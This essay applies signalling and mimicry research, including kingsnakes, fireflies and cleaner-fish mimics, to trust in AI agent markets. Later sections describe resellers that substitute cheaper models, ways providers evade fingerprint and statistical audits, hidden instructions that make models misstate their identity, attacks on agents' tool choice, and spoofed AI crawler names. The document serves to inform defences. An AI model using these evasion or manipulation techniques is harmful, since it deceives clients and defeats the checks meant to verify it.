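Suppose 70% of providers are good and a client needs to be 80% sure a provider is good before hiring it. The signal costs a good provider $10 and a bad one $30, and being hired is worth $100 to either. If every bad provider sent the signal too, the client would be only 70% sure and would hire nobody. If no bad provider sent it, the client would hire every sender, and bad providers would start sending the signal.

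Neither side can gain by changing what it does when 58% of bad providers send the signal and clients hire 30% of the senders. A client that sees the signal is then 80% sure the provider is good, which is exactly the level at which hiring and not hiring are worth the same to it. A bad provider spends $30 for a 30% chance of $100, so it breaks even, while a good one gains $20 on average. The signal raises the client's belief from 70% to 80%, but clients gain nothing from it on average, because their losses from bad providers cancel their gains from good ones.

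Vaccari finds a similar outcome with AI-assisted letters. More demanding work trials can stop all applicants from sending the same letter, but some weak applicants may still imitate the able ones.

### Text that software writes for nothing

For software agents, fluent and detailed writing no longer meets Spence's condition. A language model can write a fluent description of a broken tool as easily as one of a working tool. It can also produce a 30-page plan, with timings and special cases, for a job that the agent using it cannot do.

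A checkable detail, such as a file-size limit, still deserves more weight than self-praise, but only because the provider risks a penalty if the detail is false. If there is no penalty, the client should give the detail little weight.

Politeness no longer takes effort either. Wojtowicz and DeDeo explain that a sincere apology between people works partly because it takes effort to think through what went wrong. They cite an experiment in which people found apologies less sincere, and were less willing to forgive, when AI had done much of the writing. Help with spelling and grammar didn't have this effect. An agent's apology for a failed task costs a fraction of a cent, so a client learns more from whether the agent offers a refund.

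### Deposits

A provider could instead put down a deposit that it loses if its claim is found to be false. With the earlier figures, a $400 deposit would deter a provider that gains $100 from a lie and has a 25% chance of being caught. An honest provider gets its deposit back unless someone wrongly rules against it, but a small one may not have $400 to tie up.

A faker loses the same $400 whether or not it is rich, so wealth alone doesn't help it. But it can use one deposit to back many lies at once. If it deceives 50 clients before the first complaint is settled, it gains $5,000 and loses at most $400. The deposit therefore has to grow with the number of jobs in progress.

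A faker can also choose a more profitable lie. An agent that gains access to a company's payment system might steal far more than any honest provider could afford to deposit. A wealthy rival could also file false complaints to make honest providers lose their deposits. Such complaints raise e in the formula and can leave no deposit size that works.

### Fresh tasks

A client can test an agent on new tasks whose answers the client already knows or can easily check. Suppose a good agent gets 95% of such tasks right and a bad one 70%. The good agent has about a 60% chance of getting ten out of ten and the bad one about 3%, so a perfect score multiplies the odds that the agent is good by about 21. A client that was 70% sure the agent was good would become 98% sure.

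Galdin and Silbert suggest something similar for human hiring, using either tests that AI cannot game or short trial jobs. Wojtowicz and DeDeo warn that AI weakens tests of people, because someone with a good model can give answers they don't understand. A client hiring software has less reason to care who or what produces the answer, as long as the same system will do the real work.

A faker with money can forward the test to an expensive model or a human expert, then use a cheap model for the work that follows. The test no longer costs the faker more than it costs an honest provider that always uses the expensive model.

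The client can respond by mixing disguised test tasks into its ordinary work. A faker that can't tell which tasks are tests would have to use the expensive model for everything, which would make its claim true. But the tests can be hard to disguise, because a provider that sees many clients' requests can look for repeated tasks and for questions that nobody would need answered.

### Exposure to penalties

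A provider can also agree in advance to a penalty for false claims, for example by signing a contract that makes it liable for them. This requires no deposit, but the client has to be able to collect the penalty. A wasp with a false face gets hurt itself, but an agent can be deleted and replaced by a copy, so the penalty has to reach the person or company that profits from the agent's claims.

A well-funded faker can sign the contract through a company with no assets, which leaves the client nothing to collect. The faker can also operate from a country whose courts won't enforce the judgment, or spend enough on lawyers that most clients give up. If a new identity is easy to get, it can abandon the old one. A promise to pay is therefore better evidence from a company with a lot to lose than from one that nobody can find.

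Someone also has to punish liars. A wasp that exposes a bluffer can win a higher rank, but a client that paid three cents for a wrong answer gains nothing by suing. A registry or payment company could pursue many small complaints together.

Penalties work worst when clients rarely notice false claims. If a provider gains $100 from each false contract summary and clients discover only one in a hundred, the penalty must be at least $10,000 to offset the gain. If clients or courts wrongly blamed honest providers just as often, even that penalty would not separate them from dishonest ones.

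## Snakes, fireflies and cleaner fish: how imitators use trust

A paper wasp whose facial markings exaggerate its strength risks being attacked by rivals, but many animals send false signals that no receiver punishes. The deception works as long as enough other animals send the same signal truthfully. Biologists call this mimicry, and their research helps explain how common imitators can become before receivers stop trusting the signal.

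### Three parties

In mimicry, the original sends a true signal, the mimic copies it, and the receiver treats the mimic as it would treat the original. (Biologists call the original the "model", a term unrelated to AI models.) The mimic need not intend anything. A snake doesn't choose its colours, but snakes whose colours keep predators away leave more offspring. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey of deception by AI systems, borrows this view from research on animal signals. It defines deception by its effects: the signal gives the receiver a false belief, and the receiver then acts in a way that benefits the sender.

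In Batesian mimicry, which the naturalist Henry Walter Bates proposed in 1862, a harmless species copies the warning of a dangerous one. In Müllerian mimicry, two or more harmful species share a warning, and a predator that learns to avoid one also avoids the others. In aggressive mimicry, a predator or parasite copies something its victim finds attractive or believes is harmless.

| Type | Animal example | What a receiver does | What the resemblance does to the receiver | Software counterpart |
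|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batesian | A harmless kingsnake with a coral snake's rings | Keeps away | Costs it a meal | A harmless tool marked "destructive" |
| Müllerian | Toxic butterflies of different species with similar wings | Keeps away | Protects it from several dangers | Several dangerous tools with the same true warning |
| Aggressive | A biting fish that looks like a cleaner fish | Lets it come close | Gets it bitten | A bad tool posing as a good one |

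A bad tool that poses as a good one is therefore an aggressive mimic, and so is a service that sells a cheap AI model under a better model's name. In both cases, the agent expects help but ends up worse off than if it had stayed away.

Appearance alone doesn't reveal which type a case belongs to. Biologists long treated the viceroy butterfly as a classic Batesian mimic of the distasteful butterflies it resembles. *Mimics without models* (Pfennig and Mullen, 2010) describes later research that found the viceroy is itself toxic, so the warning on its wings is true.

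### Clay snakes in coral snake country

Coral snakes are highly venomous and have rings of red, black and yellow or white. Several harmless kingsnakes have similar rings. If predators avoid these kingsnakes because of the resemblance, they should do so only where coral snakes live.

David Pfennig, William Harcombe and Karin Pfennig published a test of this in *Nature* in 2001. They set out modelling-clay snakes, which kept the tooth marks of any animal that bit them, at 24 sites in Arizona and 16 in the Carolinas. Coral snakes lived at 22 of the 40 sites. UT Austin's *Snakes faking dangerous colors are protected only in coral snake habitat* (2001) reports about 1,200 replicas, while Endeavors, a University of North Carolina magazine, reports 1,600.

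The researchers fixed the replicas in place in groups of three. One had a kingsnake's rings, one had the same colours in lengthwise stripes, and one was plain brown. The striped replicas tested whether predators avoid bright colours regardless of pattern. Karin Pfennig scored the bites without knowing where each replica had been.

In the Arizona areas with coral snakes, the ringed replicas received about 13% of attacks, compared with the third they would have received if predators had ignored the pattern. Outside the coral snakes' range, they received about 50% in Arizona and 65% in North Carolina.

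These are shares of all attacks, so a site with more foxes or bears would not distort them. The contrast also appeared within a single Arizona mountain range, between sites no more than about three miles apart. According to UT Austin, attacks on ringed replicas rose gradually as coral snakes became rarer, farther north and at higher elevations. Few predators can have learned this caution from experience, since a coral snake's bite can kill. They seem to inherit it, and natural selection maintains it only where coral snakes kill predators that lack it.

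Where there are no coral snakes, the rings appear to be worse than having no rings, because they make a snake conspicuous without frightening predators. Yet many real mimics live in such places. Pfennig and Mullen studied 12 pairs of mimic and original among butterflies and snakes in the United States and Canada, and the mimic's range extended beyond the original's in ten of them. About 60% of the scarlet kingsnake's range has no coral snakes. Coral snakes may once have lived there and retreated, or the kingsnakes may have spread there recently and still interbreed with those that live alongside coral snakes.

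Predators that travel may also stay cautious in areas where caution no longer makes sense. An agent could make the same mistake with trust if it learned that "read-only" labels are accurate in a company's own catalogue and then assumed they were accurate in a public registry.

### Fireflies that answer the wrong species

A male firefly of the genus *Photinus* flashes as he flies, and a perched female of his species answers. Females of another genus, *Photuris*, eat other fireflies. Naturalists had suspected that they lure *Photinus* males by imitating the females' answers, but no one had observed it until James Lloyd reported it in *Aggressive Mimicry in Photuris* (1965). Later work showed that individual females of some *Photuris* species can change their answer to suit the kind of male passing by.

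A *Photuris* female that catches a male eats him and gains defensive chemicals that she cannot make herself, but most males escape. Lloyd watched one *Photuris* species hunt four prey species in the field and found capture rates of 4%, 9%, 20% and 54%. *Deceptive Seduction by Femme Fatale Fireflies and Its Avoidance by Males* (Maquitico, Coronado and colleagues, 2024) reports 92 observations of hunting females of a different species in a Mexican forest, only nine of which ended in a catch. Each male's risk was lower still, because a female usually attracted several males.

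The males' behaviour helps to explain the low rate. They approach females of their own species directly, but they often stayed in the air within a metre of the *Photuris* female, exchanging signals for minutes without coming closer. Many apparently notice that something is wrong. The hunter can fail often and still benefit, because answering again takes little effort and one male is a meal that takes hours to eat.

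### Fish that pose as cleaners

On coral reefs, the bluestreak cleaner wrasse eats parasites off other fish, which hold a particular pose to invite it. The bluestriped fangblenny can take on the colours of a young cleaner, but it tears off scales and flesh. In *Frequency-dependent success of aggressive mimics in a cleaning symbiosis*, Cheney and Côté (2005) found that the blennies' attacks succeeded more often where blennies were rarer relative to real cleaners.

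Attacks also succeeded more often on reefs with more potential victims. Cheney and Côté suggest that each victim there has fewer chances to learn to avoid the mimic. A bad tool in a busy registry could benefit in the same way by cheating each client only once.

Practical Fishkeeping's *Fang blenny is definitely a mimic* describes an experiment in which Moland and Jones (2004) removed most of the cleaner fish from an area. The blennies became about 20% less likely to get a meal, but they also dropped their disguise, so the experiment doesn't separate the value of having cleaners nearby from the value of looking like one.

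Biologists disagree about how the disguise works. Johnson and Hull watched 14 blennies in Indonesia for *Interactions between fangblennies (Plagiotremus rhinorhynchus) and their potential victims* (2006). Only 7.4% of attacks on fish posing to be cleaned succeeded, compared with 71.6% of surprise attacks. They concluded that mimicry does little to attract victims and mainly lets blennies hunt where adult cleaners are common.

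Cheney, Cortesi and Nilsson Sköld, in *Regulation, constraints and benefits of colour plasticity in a mimicry system*, found that small blennies coloured like cleaner fish attacked no more successfully than orange ones hiding in shoals of orange fish, though they compared only 24 individuals. The disguise may therefore work more by not alarming victims than by attracting them. Similarly, a bad tool may not need to look better than its rivals if agents sometimes pick tools that look ordinary.

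### How many mimics a signal can survive

Let m be the share of mimics among all senders of a signal. If a receiver cannot tell mimics from originals, the signal is true with probability 1 − m. By the earlier rule for acting on a claim, with G the gain from trusting an original and L the loss from trusting a mimic, trust pays when

$$m<\frac{G}{G+L}.$$

Suppose a good tool saves an agent's user $1 and a bad one costs the user $20. The limit is then 1/21, so trusting the tools loses money on average if more than about 4.8% of them are bad.

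Below the limit, mimics can do a lot of damage without destroying trust. If 3% of the tools are bad, the average gain from using one is 0.97 × $1 − 0.03 × $20, or $0.37. The bad tools remove almost two thirds of the benefit, but the agent should still use the tools, because ignoring them gains nothing. This is why rare mimics can persist even when each one is very harmful.

Agents also learn slowly about rare dangers from experience. If exactly one tool in 21 is bad, an agent has a 38% chance of trying 20 tools without encountering a bad one. It could easily conclude that the market is safe when trusting tools no longer has a net benefit.

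Warnings can remain useful despite far more imitation. For a predator, trusting the rings means leaving the snake alone. Suppose attacking a coral snake does as much harm as missing 20 meals, and a kingsnake provides one meal. G is then 20 and L is 1, so the predator should avoid ringed snakes unless more than 95% of them are harmless. The success of kingsnakes therefore gives us no reason to expect that agents could tolerate many bad tools posing as good ones.

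Fireflies show that an attractive signal can also survive many mimics if most victims escape. Suppose a male who stays alive will mate two more times, and an approach to a mimic kills him one time in ten. Approaching a mimic then loses him 0.2 matings on average, while approaching a real female gains him one. He should answer the flashes as long as fewer than 83% of them come from mimics. At a capture rate of 54%, the highest that Lloyd recorded, the limit falls to 48%.

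Each mimic also gains less as mimics become more common, because receivers grow wary of the signal. Biologists call this negative frequency dependence. Shine, Brown and Goiran (2022), in *Frequency-dependent Batesian mimicry maintains colour polymorphism in a sea snake population*, followed harmless sea snakes of three colour forms in New Caledonia for 18 years. The number of new snakes of each form rose in years when that form was unusually rare and fell when it was unusually common, which the researchers attribute to mimicry.

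### Why crude copies work

The clay kingsnakes were inaccurate copies of coral snakes. The red rings touch the yellow ones on a North American coral snake but not on a kingsnake. A person can learn this difference from a rhyme, yet predators in areas where coral snakes live left the replicas alone.

Signal-detection theory, which engineers first used to pick out aircraft on noisy radar screens, offers an explanation. Oaten, Pearce and Smyth applied it to mimicry in 1975, and Sherratt used it in 2002 to explain imperfect mimics. On this account, originals and mimics both vary, and a receiver gets only a brief or blurred look, so it can mistake either one for the other. It has to decide how much like a mimic an animal must look before it attacks.

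Let V be the value of eating a mimic and H the harm from attacking an original. If a certain appearance x occurs with frequency f among mimics and g among originals, the predator should attack an animal that looks like x only when

$$\frac{f(x)}{g(x)}>\frac{(1-m)H}{mV}.$$

The more harmful the original species is, the more obviously fake an animal has to look before a predator should attack it. The table shows the share of mimics a predator should attack if half of the lookalikes are mimics and half are originals, and appearances in each group follow a bell curve of the same width.

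| Average difference between mimics and originals | Original as harmful as 2 lost meals | Original as harmful as 20 lost meals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 42% | 0.6% |
| 2 standard deviations | 74% | 31% |
| 3 standard deviations | 90% | 69% |

A mimic two standard deviations away from the original is a poor copy, but if the original is dangerous enough, a predator should still attack only 31% of such mimics. That rate drops to 6% if only one lookalike in ten is a mimic.

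Pike and Burman (2023), in *Model aversiveness and the evolution of imperfect Batesian mimics*, tested the prediction that poor copies are safer when attacking the original is more harmful. People had to tell artificial "originals" from "mimics", and attacking an original brought either a mild electric shock or a harmless vibration. The results fitted the prediction, though Pike and Burman describe the earlier evidence as equivocal. In a computer simulation reported in *From Cues to Signals*, predators saw through a disguise 90% of the time. The share of prey copying a poisonous species was 42% lower than with perfect disguise when the poison was weakest, and 27% lower when it was one level stronger.

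Receivers may also check only a few features of a signal, and Maquitico and colleagues note that a mimic has to copy only the features the receiver checks. *Cognitive Dimensions of Predator Responses to Imperfect Mimicry* describes experiments from 1935 in which inexperienced birds attacked both wasps and their mimics. After meeting a wasp, the birds also avoided harmless flies that only roughly resembled it.

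The two explanations for why crude copies succeed have different consequences for software. A receiver that accepts a copy because it has weighed the risks is already doing its best, but one that accepts it because it looks at the wrong features would benefit from better checks. An agent that trusts a familiar tool name and ignores the publisher is looking at the wrong features.

If a bad tool does 20 times as much harm as a good one does good, then by the same theory an agent should reject any tool that looks slightly wrong. The payoffs themselves therefore don't justify accepting crude copies of good tools.

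### What the defences cost honest senders

Receivers can learn from bad experiences, but some are harmed before they learn. *Who Resembles Whom*, a study of lookalike reef fish, describes the false cleanerfish, another species that imitates the cleaner wrasse. A victim sometimes poses for the mimic and gets bitten several times in quick succession before it starts to keep away. Experienced fish can tell the two species apart and avoid or attack the mimic. Until a bitten fish can do so, it may also avoid real cleaners, which then lose a meal.

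It is harder for fish to learn to avoid a mimic that seldom bites. According to *The false cleanerfish relies on aggressive mimicry to bite fish fins*, the false cleanerfish feeds mainly on tubeworms on an Okinawan reef and turns to biting fins where such food is scarce. Users would likewise have trouble learning to distrust a tool that works properly on most days and steals data on a few.

Closer inspection helps the receiver more quickly, but it also makes the receiver reject some originals. Suppose the agent that gains $1 from a good tool and loses $20 on a bad one inspects a trait on which good and bad tools differ by two standard deviations.

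| Share of bad tools | Bad tools rejected | Good tools rejected | Average gain with inspection | Average gain from trusting every tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 78% | 11% | $0.73 | $0.37 |
| 10% | 92% | 27% | $0.49 | −$1.10 |

These figures assume that inspection is free and that the agent sets its standard as well as it can. Inspection lets the agent keep using the market well above the 4.8% limit, but it also harms honest providers. As bad tools become more common, the agent has to be stricter, and it turns away more than twice as many good ones.

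A receiver that can't tell mimics from originals may treat them all as enemies. The female cuckoo finch, an African bird, lays her eggs in other birds' nests and looks much like the female southern red bishop, a harmless weaver. In *Evidence for aggressive mimicry in an adult brood parasitic bird*, Feeney, Troscianko and colleagues (2015) found that one of the cuckoo finch's hosts, the tawny-flanked prinia, was as aggressive towards female bishops as towards female cuckoo finches.

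A client that blocks every new provider is using the same defence. If 5% of new providers are bad, it shuts out 19 honest ones for each bad one. Given the payoffs above, the client is right to do this when it cannot inspect new providers. An honest newcomer therefore has a strong interest in a signal that bad providers cannot copy.

### Where software differs

In nature, copying is slow and limited. A fangblenny can change colour in one to five minutes, but an adult is too large to pass for a young cleaner wrasse, and larger fish change colour less readily. Each additional mimic also has to be born and fed. A software provider can publish many word-for-word copies of a listing at once, and clients cannot tell a copy from the original by inspecting the text. In a registry with 990 good tools and 10 bad ones, 40 more bad listings would raise the bad share from 1% to 4.8%, enough to make blind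 trust unprofitable. Someone could add them in an afternoon, long before clients had learned anything from the first ten.

Loss of trust also limits deceptive tools less than it limits animal mimics. When receivers stop responding to a signal, animals that depend on deceiving them go hungry and their numbers fall. But bad tools can stay listed in a registry after trust has collapsed, unless the registry charges for listings or removes them. Good providers may leave first because they have real services to pay for.

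Software imitators can also target a single receiver. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) distinguishes several levels of deception. A stick insect deceives passively, through its shape. An opossum plays dead as a reflex when threatened. A poker player bluffs because of what the opponent is likely to believe, and would act differently against someone else.

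Most mimicry is passive, and even a *Photuris* female that changes her answer is probably responding to the male's flash, not to his beliefs. A dishonest provider, however, can study one company's agent and write a description for it alone. Its server could show that description to the company and an honest one to everybody else. The company could then infer little about its own risk from the share of bad tools in the whole registry or from other clients' good experiences with the same provider.

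Perhaps the largest difference is that many agents can run on the same AI model. If a thousand animals each had an independent 5% chance of falling for a trick, about 50 would. A thousand agents with the same model and similar instructions may nearly all fall for it or nearly all see through it. An attacker with access to the model can try different wordings in private until one works, as ToolTweak did with tool descriptions.

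Different AI models may also share weaknesses. Li and colleagues, for example, found that all five models they tested tended to take the first tool in a list. A trick that exploits a shared habit like this could work on a model the attacker has never tested, much as a predatory Australian katydid can lure cicadas of species it has never encountered. The katydid attracts males by imitating the clicks with which females answer their songs. Marshall and Hill (2009) report this in *Versatile Aggressive Mimicry of Cicadas by an Australian Predatory Katydid* and propose that the katydid exploits features common to the songs of many insects that court in duets.

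Shared models could also make defence faster. A bitten fish learns only for itself, whereas a developer can correct every agent that runs on its model with one update. But the developer has to find out about the trick first, and an agent that doesn't notice a wrong answer won't report it.

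## Services and bots that claim to be someone else

The simplest way for software to imitate a trusted sender is to use that sender's name. Some resellers charge for a well-known AI model but may run a cheaper one, and some web bots claim to be ChatGPT's or Claude's. In both cases, the receiver has to find out whether the sender has a right to the name.

### Resellers of AI models

OpenAI doesn't offer direct access to its models in China, Russia or Iran, and official prices are too high for many students and small laboratories elsewhere. Resellers serve both groups. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, call a reseller a "shadow API" if it serves regions that the model's maker excludes, issues its own access keys and doesn't publish where its answers come from. (An API is the interface through which a program sends requests to a model.)

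Researchers searched the published code of papers from two 2024 conferences and found 92 projects that used language models through an API. Of these, 21 called at least one shadow API. By searching GitHub for those APIs' addresses, the researchers identified 17 services that had been used in 187 research papers.

A reseller that substitutes a cheaper model saves money on every request, and little prevents it from doing so. Individuals without a transparent identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and four had closed by the time of writing.

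Zhang and colleagues audited three services between September and December 2025. They tested eight models on each, for a total of 24 endpoints (an endpoint is one model as sold by one service). They chose the services for their popularity, accessibility and range of models, so the endpoints are not a random sample and the results can't be generalized to the other 14 services.

The fingerprint test sends chosen questions and measures how far the answers are from those of each model on a list. The model with the nearest answers counts as the match.

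| Model sold | Match at service A | Match at service E | Match at service H |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Correct | Qwen2.5-7B |
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | GLM-4-9B | Correct |
| GPT-5-mini | Correct, but distant | Correct | GPT-5 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | Gemini-2.5-flash | Gemini-2.5-flash | Correct |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | Correct, but distant | Correct | Correct |
| Gemini-2.5-pro | Correct | Correct | Correct |
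| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | Correct, but distant | Gemma-2-9B |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | Correct | DeepSeek-Chat |

Eleven of the 24 endpoints failed the test because they matched a model other than the one sold. Test errors alone are unlikely to explain this. In a trial on endpoints whose true model the researchers knew, the test wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases, so it should flag fewer than one in 24 honest endpoints on average.

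Some of the failures don't look like fraud. Only four of the 11 endpoints matched another company's model. Two matched a larger model from the same company (GPT-4o instead of GPT-4o-mini, and GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini), which a reseller trying to save money has no reason to supply.

The GLM-4-9B matches are doubtful too. On a competition mathematics exam, those two endpoints scored only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5, which is implausibly good for a model with 9 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size, scored 3% on the same exam. The matching test can only pick models on its list, and the model actually running may not have been on it.

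The largest loss of accuracy occurred on endpoints that passed the identity check. Gemini-2.5-flash answered about 84% of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own service, but only about 37% through any of the three resellers. On a legal test, the gap was 40 to 43 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers may have run the real model with its reasoning switched off or sharply reduced. If so, the resellers named the model correctly but sold a much less capable version than buyers would expect from the name.

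The study distinguishes between different behaviour, evidence of substitution and proof of intent. A drop in accuracy shows that an endpoint doesn't reproduce the official service, but not why. A fingerprint that matches a specific other model is evidence of substitution, though not proof. Neither shows what the operator intended, since a reseller may have bought access from a supplier that swapped the model without the reseller's knowledge.

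Paying more doesn't protect the buyer. Service A charged the official price for a model sold as GPT-5 that matched GLM-4-9B, and about seven times the official price for one sold as Gemini-2.0-flash that matched a different Gemini model. Across the 24 endpoints, price didn't predict the loss of accuracy, although a sample this small could hide a moderate relationship. Some other resellers display "model verification passed" badges on their pricing pages, but a dishonest reseller can easily copy a badge.

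A false name can also distort safety research. The official Gemini-2.5-flash scored 0.90 for harmfulness under one attack that gets models to give harmful answers, while the resold versions scored about 0.67. A researcher who used a reseller would have underestimated the danger of the real model.

### Why asking the model proves little

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) show that a provider can easily control how a service answers when a buyer asks which model it is. They told models from Google, Mistral and Alibaba, in a hidden instruction, that they were LLaMA, made by Meta. The models generally said they were LLaMA, though some occasionally contradicted the instruction.

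Even without such an instruction, models in the same study could give their family name and developer but correctly answered fewer than 5% of questions about their size or compression. Asking a model what it is therefore can't expose a provider that swaps a large model for a small one from the same family. A provider can also recognise such questions and send them to the real model, while sending everything else to a cheaper one.

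When asked which model they run, honest and dishonest services that advertise GPT-5 will both answer "GPT-5" nearly every time, so the likelihood ratio for that answer is close to 1. A wrong name is better evidence, because no provider has a reason to make its service give one.

### Testing a model from outside

A fingerprint test relies on patterns across many answers, which are harder to fake than a name. In the trial on known endpoints, it missed 5% of substitutions and wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases. An auditor who starts out 50% sure that an endpoint is honest should therefore be about 95% sure after a pass and 3% sure after a failure.

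These error rates apply only if the provider isn't trying to evade detection. A dishonest provider could send the test questions to the real model, or train a cheap model to imitate it closely enough to pass.

Small changes to a model are hard to detect from its text, even if the provider does nothing to hide them. In earlier work, programs had told different models apart by their writing with about 98% accuracy, and larger models from smaller ones in the same series with 80%. Cai and colleagues trained programs to distinguish a model from a compressed copy of it, which is cheaper to run, and the programs did no better than chance.

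A statistical comparison doesn't try to name the model. It tests whether the service's answers and the genuine model's answers could come from the same source. The auditor sends both the same prompts and scores each pair of answers by how many positions contain the same token (a word or part of one). If x and x′ are answers from the genuine model, y and y′ are answers from the service, and k is the score, the distance between the two sources is

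$$D^2=E[k(x,x')]+E[k(y,y')]-2E[k(x,y)],$$

where E means the average. If the sources are the same, answers from different sources resemble each other as much as answers from one source do, and D² is zero. Chance will move it slightly away from zero in any sample. The auditor therefore shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and recalculates D². If the true grouping gives a larger value than 95% of the shuffles, the auditor concludes that the sources differ.

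A provider can escape this test by swapping the model on only some requests. If it does so on a share s of them, D² falls to s² times its full value, so doing so on one request in five leaves 4% of that value. Cai and colleagues tried this with a compressed version of a large Llama model. When they swapped the model on one request in five, the test flagged the service about 5% of the time, no more often than it would flag an honest one.

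The comparison can also raise false alarms, because the same model can give different answers on different hardware or software. Cai and colleagues set commercial services to always choose the most likely next token, which should remove the randomness. Across 100 prompts, the services' outputs still never exactly matched outputs from the researchers' own copies of the models.

The auditor also needs genuine answers to compare with. Many customers of shadow APIs can't access the official service, so the people most at risk from a false name often can't run the test.

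Some services also report the probability that the model assigned to each token it chose. An auditor can use these probabilities to detect much smaller changes to the model than the text reveals, and Cai and colleagues rate them as the strongest evidence available from software. But the auditor needs a copy of the model, which rules out closed models such as GPT-5, and a provider can stop reporting the probabilities.

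### Hardware that attests to what it runs

Some processors offer a trusted execution environment, a sealed area that protects programs and data from whoever operates the machine. The hardware computes and signs a digest of the program and model it has loaded. The digest is a short code that changes if either of them changes. The client then compares this digest with the digest of the genuine model.

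Cai and colleagues consider this hardware-based defence the most robust because it doesn't depend on how the model's answers look, so a provider can't evade it by recognising test questions or making a cheap model imitate the right style. However, the client has to trust the hardware's manufacturer instead of the provider. In the researchers' test with 64 simultaneous requests, the defence reduced tokens per second by less than 3%.

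But the provider has to offer the attestation, and a dishonest provider won't. It could also keep one attested machine to pass checks and send customers' requests elsewhere, unless each client checks that its own connection ends inside the sealed area. Even then, the provider could switch off the model's reasoning if the digest doesn't cover the settings.

Closed models are harder to verify, because their makers would have to publish the digests, and a reseller that only forwards requests has no model to attest to. A maker could instead sign each answer together with the request, the model's name and its settings. A reseller could pass on such an answer but couldn't produce one with a cheaper model. However, makers have little reason to help resellers' customers, because their terms forbid resale.

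### Web bots under borrowed names

A program that requests a web page gives its name in a line of text called a user agent, and the website has to decide whether to believe it. Many sites let known AI bots in because those bots may bring visitors, so an impostor can get past the filters by using a familiar name.

In July and August 2026, GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, saw scanners using the names of six AI crawlers. One was Anthropic's ClaudeBot, whose user agent the scanners copied character for character. The scanners came from 824 IP addresses, none of them in the ranges that the crawlers' owners publish. They were looking for files that contain passwords and cloud keys.

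One of the six names, Google-Extended, was easy to recognize as false because no Google crawler sends it. Publishers use the name in their robots.txt files to keep their pages out of AI training. A site could reject all 263,849 sessions that claimed to be Google-Extended from the name alone.

HUMAN Security's *AI Crawler Spoofing Exposed* (2025) provides the best measurement of how common such forgery is. The company compared two weeks of requests to its customers' sites in July 2025 with the official network details of 16 AI crawlers and found that 5.7% of the requests were forged. For ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages during people's conversations with ChatGPT, the share was 16.5%, or about 2 million requests a day. At that rate, by the earlier rule for mimics, a site gains from trusting the name only if the harm from a fake visit is less than about five times the benefit of a real one.

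HUMAN Security sells protection against such bots, and its customers aren't typical of the web. Figures from its competitor DataDome are lower. In *The AI Traffic Report*, PerplexityBot had the highest rate of any AI agent in February 2026, at about 2.4%. The two companies have different customers and may identify fakes differently, so the lower figures don't show that forgery became rarer.

The rate of fake visits also depends on how many genuine visits a site gets. In Search Engine Journal's *81.8% Of My ‘AI Assistant’ Traffic Was Fake*, Duane Forrester describes two weeks of visits to a newly launched site. Of 33 requests made under the names of AI assistants, 27 came from the wrong addresses, as did 692 of the 799 made under Googlebot's name. Scanners visit new sites too, but real assistants have little reason to, so most such requests to a small site can be fake.

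*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) found far fewer suspicious requests on a university's sites, only 33 of 9,103 for Googlebot. The university's filters had probably removed some fakes already. The study also looked only for requests from unusual networks, so it would have missed nearly all the forged ChatGPT-User traffic that HUMAN Security found, which came from the same Microsoft network as the real traffic.

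Checking that a bot's exact IP address is on its owner's published list works better than checking that it is close to one, because an impostor can rent an address near OpenAI's but not one of OpenAI's own. HUMAN Security saw more than 14,000 requests from one address just outside an official range. But lists go out of date, and Forrester notes that Perplexity has fetched pages from addresses it doesn't publish, so a failed check is strong evidence of forgery only when the owner keeps its list complete.

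A bot may belong to an AI company even if its user agent doesn't name the company. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) found that some chatbots used generic user agents. A site that blocks only known bot names will let these through.

### Signed requests

A signature lets a site check a bot's name without relying on IP addresses. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), a draft internet standard, describes how this would work. The bot's operator creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one and publishes the public one at a web address. The bot uses the private key to sign part of each request and includes the web address. The site fetches the public key from there and checks the signature. Only someone with the private key could have made the signature, so a bot that merely copies the name would fail the check.

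An impostor can still copy a whole signed request. If the signature covers only the site's name, anyone who intercepts the request can reuse the signature for any page on that site until it expires. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours. Signing the page's address as well limits reuse to that page.

According to the draft, a valid signature doesn't show who operates the bot, whether the bot is harmless or whether the site should grant its request. An impostor could register a web address that resembles OpenAI's, publish its own keys there and sign every request correctly. An operator with a bad record can also abandon its address and start again at a new one. Meunier and Major write that the protocol is for honest clients that want sites to recognise them.

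Signatures stop forgers from using a particular name only if sites reject unsigned requests under that name. Sites can do this safely only if the real operator signs every request. HUMAN Security reports that OpenAI signs requests from its ChatGPT agent, which HUMAN Security treats separately from the crawlers in its count. Forgers can also switch to other names. In research reported in TechRadar's *Major AI agents are being spoofed*, the security company Radware warns that they will impersonate whichever agent has the weakest verification.

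### Copied software

Impostors also offer software under familiar names. Sophos, a security company, reviewed a year of its customers' incidents up to June 2026 and confirmed 34 that involved AI. In nearly all of them, attackers had made fake versions of real AI sites or programs, such as Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot, to infect users.

An impostor's copy of a tool package can start doing harm long after a user installs it. Suppose someone publishes a package for sending email under a well-known email company's name. The first several versions work correctly, but the next also sends a copy of every message to the publisher. Users who tested the earlier versions found nothing wrong because those versions were harmless. An honest publisher would also have released harmless versions, so they are weak evidence of who the publisher is.

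A signature on each version would show that the same publisher released them all, but here that publisher was the impostor. The user needs to know whether the signing key belongs to the email company, and even that wouldn't help if the company itself released a harmful update. An agent can limit the danger by using only the version its user has reviewed, though it then misses security fixes until someone reviews the next one.

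### Signed agent cards

The same limits apply to A2A's agent cards. Specification.website's *A2A agent cards* says that signing a card is optional. Before signing, the publisher puts the card into a standard form, because otherwise a change in spacing or order would invalidate the signature. A guide from the Agentic AI Foundation explains that the client then fetches the public key from an address given with the signature and uses it to check that the signature matches the card.

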